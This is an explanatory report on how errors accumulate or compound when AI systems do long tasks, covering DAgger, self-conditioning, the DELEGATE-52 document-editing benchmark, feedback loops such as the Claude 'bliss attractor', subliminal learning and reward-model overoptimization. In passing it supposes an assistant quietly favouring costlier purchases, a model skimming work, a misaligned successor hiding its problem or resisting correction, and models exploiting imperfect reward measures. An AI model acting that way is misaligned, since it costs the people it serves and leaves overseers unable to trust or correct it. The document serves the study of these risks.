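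Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). Their method, DAgger, lets the learner attempt the task itself. An expert then labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner trains again on all the examples collected so far. After several rounds, it has trained on the kinds of trouble it tends to cause. Their analysis relies on the result that, with a suitable training method, the learner's average shortfall against the best single policy in hindsight shrinks towards zero over many such rounds.

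DAgger can bring the growth of errors back to roughly eT, but only if the task is recoverable, a condition that *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) states explicitly. A task is recoverable if an expert who took over after a mistake could limit the damage. If an expert could always put things right with a loss of u steps, the expected loss is about ueT. For a duplicate order, u is small because an assistant can learn to cancel it. But an expert can't lengthen a worktop that a workshop has already cut too short. If one mistake ruins the rest of the task even when an expert takes over, u is as large as T, and the loss again grows with the square of the task's length.

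Language models first learn to imitate human text, and developers then train many of them on the models' own attempts at tasks. This later training resembles DAgger in one respect, because the model has to act in situations that its own earlier output created. Experiments can test whether this helps in practice.

### Models that read their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues built a task so easy that almost any failure would have to come from its length. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or factual knowledge. The main experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models answering without written reasoning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best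 had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of the mistakes in it, because a longer conversation might be harder to process whatever it contains. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an inherited mistake did not lower the score by itself. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. They call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely next text will follow an error-filled record with more errors.

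This is compounding in the strict sense, since earlier errors make later ones more likely. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, became less accurate when the history contained mistakes. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns from view helped.

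The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models when they reasoned in writing before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues think that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, may have weakened the tendency to continue whatever came before. They also observed that these models worked out each answer without referring to their earlier ones. That is easy when each turn is one addition, but an assistant halfway through a kitchen project has to use its earlier measurements because it can't measure the wall again at every step.

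Most leading models now reason in this way, so self-conditioning in its original form may mostly affect older or cheaper systems. Sinha and colleagues also report it in more realistic tests, including a simulated online shop, but they describe it as a behavior of current models that further training might change.

### What happens to documents over 20 edits

In a long task, a model's earlier mistakes become part of the material it works on, so it can damage the work without detecting them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper, measured this damage with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, from accounting and recipes to crystallography and sheet music. Each environment starts from a real document and comes with 5 to 10 complex editing tasks. To imitate an ordinary workplace,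 it also includes related files that the model does not need.

Scoring long edits usually requires somebody to prepare the correct result. Laban and colleagues avoided this by choosing edits that can be reversed. In one task, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, it then receives those files and an instruction to merge them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. The researchers chained ten such round trips, or 20 interactions, so that each edit started from the previous edit's output.

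Each domain has its own scoring program, which compares the content of the documents and ignores their wording. For example, changing the butter in a recipe from 200 grams to 800 lowers the score considerably, but writing "0.2 kg" instead of "200 g" does not lower it.

All 19 models damaged the documents. By the end, the three best (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4) had lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all models was about half. The right-hand column below gives the score each model would have reached if every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first.

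| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions | Score after 20 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | less than 1% |

GPT 5.4 kept 71.5% of the content, compared with the 56% that a constant rate of loss would predict. The other models in the table also did better than their first round trip implied, though by very different margins. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test may not predict how well a model will do on a long task.

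Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions for four OpenAI models. The scores kept falling throughout, but more slowly as the runs went on. GPT 5.4 lost about 27 points in the first 20 interactions of these longer runs and about 14 in the next 80, ending at 58.7%. At a constant rate it would have ended near 5%.

The slowdown has several possible explanations that don't require the model to have improved during the task. Some documents are more fragile, and these suffer most of their damage early, as the hard tasks did in the earlier example. Laban and colleagues also reused the same few edits, and an edit that has already lost a footnote can't lose it again. But they still found new errors when edits were repeated, so repetition can't fully explain the slowdown.

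Most of the damage looks more like accumulation, in the sense used here, than the compounding the paper describes, since later round trips did less harm on average than earlier ones. For example, each additional 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process) in a document lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. The loss grew about fivefold while the work grew tenfold, although the paper says the effect snowballs. Either way, long documents are a practical concern, because one of 10,000 tokens had only 59.9% of its content intact after 20 interactions, against 91.4% for one of 1,000 tokens.

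### A few large failures

Although the averages declined smoothly, individual documents came back nearly intact from most round trips and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a round trip in which a document lost at least 10 points. These failures explained most of the damage in every model, from 81% for GPT 5.4 to 97% for the weakest model.

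GPT 5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. If every later round trip had carried the same risk in every run, about 78% of runs would have had at least one critical failure by the end, but only about 55% did. The gap again suggests that some documents and edits are much riskier than others. Stronger models had fewer large failures, and had them later, but were no better at avoiding small errors.

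The total in the purchasing example was predictable because the example assumed that no single decision could matter much. Editing a ledger 20 times breaks that assumption, because a single edit can matter a lot even if it looks routine. A user who wants to protect the ledger would do better to look for sudden large changes than for small mistakes that build up steadily.

However, large changes can be hard to notice. The weaker models mostly deleted content, and a reader may notice that half a document is missing. The frontier models mostly kept the content but introduced errors into it. For example, a ledger with the right number of entries but several altered amounts can pass a quick inspection.

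### Where delegation already works

Python code was the main exception. Of the 19 models, 17 carried it through the 20 interactions without loss, and it was the only domain where most models reached 98%, the score at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that score in 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on code and on highly structured or repetitive documents than on ordinary prose. Laban and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models are strongest where a program can check the answer, because developers can use that check as a reward in training.

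Models have also improved quickly between generations. GPT 4o scored 14.7% and GPT 5.4 scored 71.5%, and the versions tested were only 16 months apart. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, so its figures should not be read as estimates for GPT-6 Astra or later models.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a response to the attention the study received, calls the benchmark a stress test. Commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and with tools built for a particular kind of document. Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code, and all four did slightly worse with them, but the researchers did not claim to have built the best possible system. Their results describe a model working alone, with nobody looking at the document between edits, so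 they don't measure how much of the damage a person's review would repair.

### A million steps without an error

At the other extreme, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The puzzle requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. At an error rate of 0.001 per move and with no repair, the chance of finishing would be effectively zero.

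The system treated each move as a separate small task. It collected at least three answers for each move, discarded any with signs of error, such as a faulty format, and kept asking until one answer had enough votes. After the first three rounds, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially until none remained. The method worked even under a weaker rule, in which the first answer to reach a fixed number of votes won.

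Voting at each step can make errors very rare. Suppose a single answer is right 99.9% of the time, answers are independent, and a move wins when it leads by three votes. Even if all the wrong answers agree, a wrong move wins only about once in a billion steps, so the chance of any error in the entire puzzle is about 0.1%. Voting once at the end would not achieve this, because by then most attempts contain an error. Sinha and colleagues found only marginal gains when they took majority votes on the results of many steps at a time.

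The repair depended on several features of the puzzle. The procedure was known in advance. The state of the disks was small enough to give to the model in full at each move, so the model did not have to read a long record of its own work. Every move had one right answer, which made votes easy to count. The system could also wait for the vote before moving anything.

Most importantly, the right move had to be the model's most common answer at every step. Repeated sampling removes random errors but not systematic ones, so the run would have failed if the model had consistently got even one position wrong. A few moves took many more rounds than the others, which suggests that the model's answers were less consistent on those moves.

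Some parts of the kitchen job have these features. For example, the assistant could calculate each cabinet's width several times and compare the answers before ordering. But if it designed the kitchen ten times, it would probably produce ten different designs, several of them good, and it couldn't determine by majority vote which one the household would like.

### Competence and intent

In the running-total task, the document test and the puzzle, the researchers fixed the right result in advance, so the models did not have to guess what anybody wanted. They also had nothing obvious to gain from a wrong total or an altered recipe. The models seem to have failed through lack of skill, which would also explain why newer models do so much better on DELEGATE-52.

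These errors could also come from a lack of effort rather than a lack of skill. A model that skimmed a long ledger because training had rewarded it for finishing quickly might return the same file as one that tried hard and lost its place. The scores can't distinguish the two because they measure only what survived in the document. Microsoft adds that the scores don't measure whether the model completed the requested edit or whether a user would have been satisfied.

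The same tests would not detect a slightly wrong motive in a highly competent assistant. If the kitchen assistant measured every wall correctly and lost nothing from its lists, but tended to choose the more expensive of two suitable cabinets, that tendency would not lower its score on DELEGATE-52.

In one kitchen project, the lean costs the household $20, or 0.1% of a $20,000 budget, which is far less than the cost of a worktop cut to the wrong length. For a single long task in 2026, competence is therefore a much larger worry. But better models should make fewer measuring mistakes, and these experiments give no evidence that the $20 will shrink too. People will also give a more reliable assistant longer jobs and interrupt it less, so it will make more of its choices before anyone checks the bill.

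## What happens when AI outputs shape later inputs

The kitchen assistant's lean towards the more expensive cabinet costs the household $20 once if nothing later depends on the purchase, but often something does. A developer may train the next version of the assistant on records of what households bought, sellers adjust their stock and prices to what sells, and the household gets used to better cabinets. An error in one round of decisions then becomes part of the input to the next.

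### A simple model of feedback

Suppose that each round passes on some of the existing divergence and adds a little more:

next divergence = g × present divergence + b.

A round might be one turn of a conversation, one year of shopping or one new version of a model. The new error in each round is b, and g is the factor by which the old error shrinks or grows on its way into the next round. With b = 0.01 and no divergence at the start, three values of g give very different results:

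| Rounds | g = 0.9 | g = 1 | g = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 26 |

If g is below 1, each round removes part of the existing error, and divergence levels off at b/(1 − g), where the amount removed equals the new error, b. If g is exactly 1, none of the existing error is removed and divergence grows linearly. If g is above 1, each round amplifies the existing error, so errors compound. After ten rounds, the three cases are still close enough that ordinary noise could hide the difference.

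g is the share of a system's input that comes from its own earlier output, multiplied by how strongly the system reacts to that input. Suppose the purchasing assistant bases 90% of its estimate of the household's budget on its own past purchases and 10% on what the household tells it. If it copies the pattern in those purchases faithfully, g is 0.9. If it exaggerates the pattern by a sixth, g is 1.05.

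Information from outside the loop lowers g. If the exaggerating assistant took 20% of its evidence from the household instead of 10%, g would fall to 0.93 and divergence would settle at 0.15. If it took half its evidence from the household, divergence would settle at 0.024. This is still more than twice b, because outside information dilutes old error without removing the bias that produces new error.

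A stable loop can therefore settle in the wrong place. At g = 0.99, divergence levels off at 1, a hundred times the error each round adds. Someone who looked at the system only after it had settled would see no drift.

### Models that process their own output

The children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message from one to the next, is a loop of this kind. Perez, Kovač and colleagues ran it with language models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024). They gave a model a text written by a person and told it to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They then gave the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. They used six models and 20 starting texts, and tracked each text's toxicity, positivity, length and difficulty (roughly, the years of schooling a reader would need).

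To find where the chains were heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicted a property's final value from its initial one:

final = I + s × initial.

Applying this repeatedly gives the feedback equation, with I in place of b and s in place of g, which settles at I/(1 − s). They call that point an attractor. Every combination of model, instruction and property was in the stable regime. Because s describes a whole chain, the pull at each step can be very slight. If s were 0.5, the text would lose half its distance from the attractor over 50 steps, but each step would remove only about 1.4% of the remaining distance.

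The attractors were stronger when the instruction left more freedom. Rephrasing largely preserved the spread of positive and negative texts, while continuing a text pulled it towards the model's typical output. Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero, which was welcome, but other changes had no obvious merit. For example, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, and GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

Short tests sometimes misidentified the better model. When the instruction was to take inspiration from the text, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. These are old, small models, and their chains had no human readers who might have objected. But Perez and colleagues' point about testing applies regardless of a model's age. A developer who scores single answers measures something close to b and learns little about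 g.

Research on the evolution of language offers a reason why the end point depends so much on the model. In iterated learning, each learner learns a language from the previous learner's examples and then produces examples for the next. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) cites a result by Griffiths and Kalish that the language passed down such a chain eventually reflects the learners' own expectations. Learners use those expectations to fill gaps in the examples, and the effects accumulate over many generations.

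The effect can be strong even when copying errors are rare. Suppose a community has two words, A and B, for the same thing. In each generation, 2% of learners who hear B end up using A, and 1% of learners who hear A end up using B. The share of people using A then follows the feedback equation with g = 0.97 and b = 0.02, and it settles at two-thirds whichever words the first generation used. If everybody starts with B, about 63% use A after 100 generations, even though at least 98% of learners in each generation copy correctly.

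Simulations have produced a similar result from a learning bias in neural networks. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation in which 300 generations of ten simple networks each learned words for quantities. The networks learned words like "at least three", which stay true when the number goes up, slightly more easily than words like "an even number". Over the generations, the initially random vocabularies shifted towards the easier kind.

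More data at each step weakens this pull. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, showed that a chain of learners can preserve a language indefinitely if each training session is slightly longer than the last. Without that increase, learners are eventually taught nothing they did not already know. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the theory to language models that train on their own text. Its chains passed on 50,000 passages per round, more than people pass on in typical experiments of this kind. The larger amount of data slows the amplification of bias but does not end it.

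### When copies of Claude talk to each other

Anthropic reported the best-known case of such drift in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025). It connected two copies of the model and told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, with spiritual poetry, strings of emoji or empty messages. In a sample of 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

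Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the attractor to a small bias that nothing corrects. Training made Claude friendly, open-minded and curious, and perhaps gave it a slight bias towards hippie interests. The bias is undetectable in an answer about flatworm genetics, but when each message responds only to the previous one, hundreds of slight biases can add up. The post compares this with asking ChatGPT to reproduce a picture and then feeding each copy back in. After enough rounds, the people in the picture turn into grotesque racial caricatures, perhaps because of a slight bias towards adding diversity that nobody would notice in one image.

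Astral Codex Ten calls this "just a theory" and leaves open how the bias grows. If every turn adds the same small bias and nothing pulls the topic back, g is about 1. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, describe a version in which each copy returns a slightly intensified form of its partner's enthusiasm, which would put g above 1, at least at first. The transcripts fit either account, since a conversation that has faded into silence can't drift much further.

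The evidence on what prevents the drift is better. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before reaching the bliss state. In automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations reached that state within 50 turns. Anthropic also screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an earlier snapshot of the model, and flagged 0.71% for signs of extreme happiness. About 4% of those flagged, or some 70 conversations, formed a group of philosophical exchanges about consciousness. The screening looked for happiness and may have missed other cases, but human users who bring their own subject seem to keep the model on it.

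Later models from several companies behave in the same way when left to themselves. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached the spiritual phase in the first half of their conversations and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified the conversations, including its own.)

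In Ko and Geiping's experiment, two copies of a model debated one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. The researchers turned each message into a list of numbers representing its content and style. Their main score for how distinct the models' end points were is weaker evidence than they suggest. It compares a model's distance from its nearest neighbour with the model's own internal spread, and they treat any value above 1 as separation. But the distance includes that spread, so the score can never be below 1, and two models with identical end points would score about 2. Four of the eight reported scores are below 2. Two other findings are more convincing evidence. Repeated runs of the same model returned to similar regions, and the models still drew apart without the assigned roles.

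When Ko and Geiping paired different models, Claude Haiku changed little and its partners picked up its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano readily adopted its partners' habits. Connecting different vendors' systems may therefore spread the tendencies of the model that changes least, whereas averaging independent answers from the same systems would at least dilute those tendencies.

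### People who adapt to the system that learns from them

Consulting an AI system may slightly change a person's opinion, which a developer may then collect as training data for the next model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) cites experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2024) in which biases grew as people and AI systems interacted. The paper adds that this kind of evidence comes from artificial laboratory tasks, such as sorting images into two categories, and usually covers only AI's influence on people. Its own model also includes people's influence on AI.

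In a hypothetical case, one AI adviser and 100 people are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person keeps making measurements, which are noisy but right on average. Everybody tells the AI what they currently believe, and the AI pools the answers and reports the result. People mistakenly treat this report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions. They count their evidence twice, become more confident, and report that greater confidence back to the AI.

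What happens next depends on how much weight the AI gives each person's belief (λ₁) and how much weight each person gives the AI's (λ₂). With N participants including the AI, the threshold is

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1.

With 100 people, both weights need only exceed 0.1 to cross the threshold. Below it, new measurements eventually correct the group, but above it, confidence grows faster than measurements come in, so early opinions outweigh everything people learn later. In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, the group converged on the truth when the product was 0.9, but all 15 runs converged on a false value when it was 1.1.

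"False" here means different from the truth, possibly only slightly. Because the measurements in this model are unbiased, a large group could settle permanently on a value very close to the right one. The result would be more worrying if the AI also had a bias of its own, which the model leaves out. The threshold is harder to cross in a large population than the formula suggests because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to trust each source less as a group grows.

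They also simulated the loop in ordinary language. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 nano played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and another copy played a trusted authority that summarised everybody's views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On whether Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, the group began evenly divided and ended close to one extreme after 200 rounds. However, all the simulated people were the same language model, so the results may reflect the opinions that model tends to settle on rather than how human beliefs change.

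Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from actual use in WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. If people and models were reinforcing each other's ideas, variety should fall, and fall faster after each update to a model trained on newer human data. The trend turned downwards at all three updates they could examine. But over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5.

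Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six estimates showed variety falling after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers say they do not know why the drops occurred and describe the evidence as preliminary. A fall in variety also does not necessarily mean that users hold false beliefs or end up with outcomes they would reject.

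*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) offers no data, but it describes a feedback loop in a single user's long relationship with an assistant. The assistant infers what lies behind a message and writes a reply that reflects the inference, and the reply stays in the record as evidence for the next inference. In Yao's example, an exhausted user repeatedly refuses to finish a report. The assistant, which has learned how much the user's job matters, treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to finish it. The user eventually gives in, feels proud and trusts the assistant more. Satisfaction can therefore rise while the assistant pays less attention to what the user has just said, which would make the mechanism hard to measure by asking users.

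The user's preferences may change too. Qiu and colleagues cite Carroll and colleagues (2024) in criticising alignment methods that assume the system cannot influence human feedback. Suppose the purchasing assistant always aims 2 cents above what the household considers normal, and the household gets used to each new level within a year. A yearly survey would show a gap of 2 cents every time, but after ten years the household would be paying 20 cents more per purchase than it originally wanted.

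Whether the other 18 cents count as divergence depends on which preferences set the standard. If the household has found that better detergent is worth the money, its current preference seems the right standard, and the assistant has helped it. If it has merely stopped noticing the price, its old preference is a better standard. The receipts are the same in both cases, so a developer who trains on them will treat the higher price as what the household wants.

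Several things could weaken these loops. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without learning from human opinion, though they regard the combined effect as an open question. Unlike a system trained on approval, a system trained against measured results, such as whether a bridge design holds, has an outside source of correction. Users who knew that an adviser was partly repeating their own views could give it less weight, which would lower λ₂. For matters of taste there is no fact to check, so a developer would have to record what people wanted before the system influenced them, or ask people who had never used it.

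### Systems that help build their successors

A model can shape its successor by writing training examples, grading answers or doing some of the research, and some of its traits may pass on without anyone choosing them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an example they called "subliminal learning". They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained only on these numbers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

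Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that traits pass through unrelated data much less reliably than it first appeared. This matters because filtering such data would offer little protection if traits passed through it easily. LoRA is a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original parameters unchanged and training a small added component, whose rank limits how complex a change it can make. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32, but only 1% at rank 2 and 22% at rank 256.

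The effect also depended on the wording around the data. When the researchers trained the student with an introductory instruction that named it as Qwen, then tested it without that instruction, the rank-32 figure fell to 12.9%. When Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters instead of a small add-on, the transfer disappeared. Their main tests used open models with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's training service, whose workings OpenAI does not disclose, so the case for calling the effect an artefact is weaker for those models.

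A model can also inherit a bias without a hidden channel. If an older model grades its successor's purchases and slightly overrates brand names, the successor will learn from those grades to favour them. In the feedback equation, g is the share of the older model's bias that remains after the successor is trained. Fresh human judgements reduce g, and so does testing each successor against what people want instead of against its predecessor's answers.

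The tendencies of models talking to copies of themselves have changed across generations, rather than simply growing stronger. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests, lists consciousness as the most common topic for pairs of Claude Opus 4, at about 35% of conversations. For Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 7* of the same summary lists uncertainty as the most common topic, at 50%, and reports that 55% of conversations ended in "coherent meta-loops" instead of bliss. Anthropic presumably changed many things between these models, so the comparison cannot isolate what was inherited, but it does suggest that new training can shift the attractor these conversations settle into.

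The risk is different when a successor might lose the right motive altogether. Suppose an intent-aligned system tells a company that it can build a successor that will beat the company's rivals but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. The system has been honest and offered what its principal asked for, and the company may accept if it fears going out of business. If the company accepts such an offer ten times, the risks are independent, and nobody repairs a failure, the chance that the last system is aligned is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

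That result depends on each of those conditions. If the same underlying flaw accounts for the risk at every step, the chain either fails at the start or not at all, and the chance stays at 90%. The chance also stays high if each aligned system is better than the last at aligning its successor. If the risk halves at every step, the chance is about 81% after ten steps and barely falls after that. People who expect this kind of improvement see the danger as something to get through once. Others expect that competitors will keep having opportunities to progress faster by accepting more risk, in which case the risk per step may not fall at all.

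Repair can help even if the risk stays at 10%. Suppose that, whenever a system is misaligned, there is a 50% chance that people notice and replace it with an aligned one at the next step. The chance of alignment then settles at about 83%. If they succeed only 10% of the time, the chance of alignment falls to 55% after ten steps and continues towards 50%. This assumes that a misaligned system is no harder to replace than an ordinary faulty one, which would be untrue if the system hid the problem or resisted correction.

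### Sellers who adapt to the assistant

The purchasing assistant could be part of a loop even if its developer never changed it, because sellers can adapt to what it buys. Suppose it is slightly more willing to pay for listings with long descriptions. Sellers notice that these listings sell for more, so they lengthen their descriptions and charge a little more. If the developer later updates the assistant using data on recent purchases, those higher prices will look normal.

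Suppose sellers turn each cent of overpayment in one round into 1.5 cents in the next, and the assistant bases 60% of its fair-price estimate on recent purchases and the rest on an independent record of costs. Then g is 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, and the assistant's 2-cent bias settles at 20 cents per purchase. For the 100 million households, the annual loss rises from $200 million to $2 billion.

If the assistant took 70% from recent purchases instead, g would be 1.05. The overpayment would pass $1 in the 26th round and reach $52 by the 100th, on a product that should cost $20. Households would stop using the assistant long before then. The more plausible danger is an overpayment that grows for a few years and levels off just below the point where people complain.

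Competition might prevent even that. If the assistant still chooses mainly on price, a seller who charges 20 cents too much loses sales to competitors who don't, so the factor of 1.5 should shrink as the overpayment grows. These numbers are invented, and none of the experiments on conversations, beliefs or training data involved sellers trying to profit from a model's lean.

Higher prices could also hide the loss. If sellers raised their prices for everyone, the household would also have paid more when shopping for itself, so the measured divergence might stay at 2 cents per purchase while the real cost rose. A fair comparison would need prices from a market the assistant had not influenced, which becomes harder to find as more households delegate their shopping.

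Sellers could cause this without understanding the assistant, by keeping the listings that sold well and dropping the others.

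## How selecting by an imperfect measure gives errors a direction

Sellers select by a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, when they keep the listings that sold well. So does an assistant that buys the product with the highest estimated value, or a developer who releases the version with the best ratings. If the assistant picked products at random, the random errors in its estimates would cancel over many purchases. When it picks by the estimates, the errors stop cancelling, because overestimating a product makes the assistant more likely to pick it.

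### Why the winner's score is usually too high

Suppose the assistant compares 100 packs of detergent. Their true values to the household follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of $1. The assistant's estimate of each pack's value has an independent error, also normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 50 cents. The estimates have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and so a standard deviation of $1.12.

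On average, the highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning estimate is therefore about $2.80 above the average pack's value. Error accounts for a fifth of the variance in the estimates (0.25 out of 1.25) and also for a fifth of the winner's lead. On average, the winning estimate is 56 cents too high, and the winning pack's true value is $2.24 above the average pack's. The winning estimate is too high in about nine cases out of ten.

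Selection has turned errors that averaged zero into a bias of 56 cents, which recurs in every such purchase. The household still gains from selection, because its pack is worth $2.24 more than a random one, and that gain is only about 11% smaller than a perfect judge would have achieved. The bias mostly hurts people who rely on the uncorrected estimate, for example when deciding whether to buy at all. The assistant can correct for it by multiplying every pack's estimated lead over the average by 0.8, and the same pack still ranks first.

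The problem is worse if the assistant judges some products less accurately than others. Suppose it judges 50 packs exactly and the other 50 with an error that has a standard deviation of $1. The two groups are equally good, but the assistant picks a pack from the badly judged group about 88% of the time. Selection therefore favours the products that are judged least accurately, such as a new brand with three reviews. Shrinking the less reliable estimates would help, but only if the assistant knows which ones they are.

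### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve, but they can be more common in real data. Suppose that one listing in 1,000 also contains a fault, such as a misplaced decimal point in the price, that raises its estimate by a huge and unpredictable amount. A faulty listing ranks above every sound one, and if there are several, the one with the largest fault ranks first. The top-ranked pack is then no better on average than one picked at random.

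| Packs compared | Winner's average error, no faults | Winner's average true value, no faults | Winner's average true value, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.34 | $1.38 | $1.36 |
| 100 | $0.56 | $2.24 | $2.03 |
| 1,000 | $0.72 | $2.90 | $1.07 |
| 10,000 | $0.86 | $3.44 | about $0 |

Without the faults, a wider search always helps. With them, it helps up to a hundred packs or so, and then the gain disappears.

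Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, raising the score required for acceptance eventually brings the expected true value of accepted options back to that of an unselected option. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. "Catastrophic" here means that selection gains nothing, not that it leaves people worse off.

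Light tails don't guarantee a good result if the error depends on true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the error averages zero at every level of true value, but is large for middling options and absent for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then come from middling options with large positive errors. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value approaches a limit of one standard deviation above average, the top of the middling range, not the average as Kwa and colleagues state. An assistant that recognised excellent detergents and misjudged ordinary ones would have this problem.

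### What happens to reward models

Developers select by an imperfect measure whenever they train a language model on human feedback. They collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a fixed "gold-standard" reward model took the place of people. Other reward models learned from its judgements and served as proxies. As training against a proxy continued, the gold score first rose and then fell, an effect they called overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the formula

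gain = d(α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's behaviour has moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and the amount of its training data. By this formula, the gain falls to zero when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. In that study, less capable models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Relying on length pushes errors in one direction, because if judges slightly prefer longer answers, a model that learns this preference too well makes every answer longer. Correcting for length in training did not reduce overoptimization.

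Heavy tails are probably not the explanation. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores mostly looked normal or at least light-tailed. When they searched for text that would score extremely high, they found only modest scores. They suspect instead that the error and the true value are related, so that the answers a reward model overrates most tend to have features people dislike. The models were small, and the search could not cover every possible text.

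More recent work suggests that collecting more feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model training as something very close to the detergent problem, in which a chooser must pick the best of many normally distributed options from noisy comparisons. They show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

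where M is the number of comparisons people have supplied and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Picking the best of 100 options corresponds to a K of about 3.6. Their upper bound on the gain is then 2.69 standard deviations, not far above the 2.51 that a perfect judge achieves.

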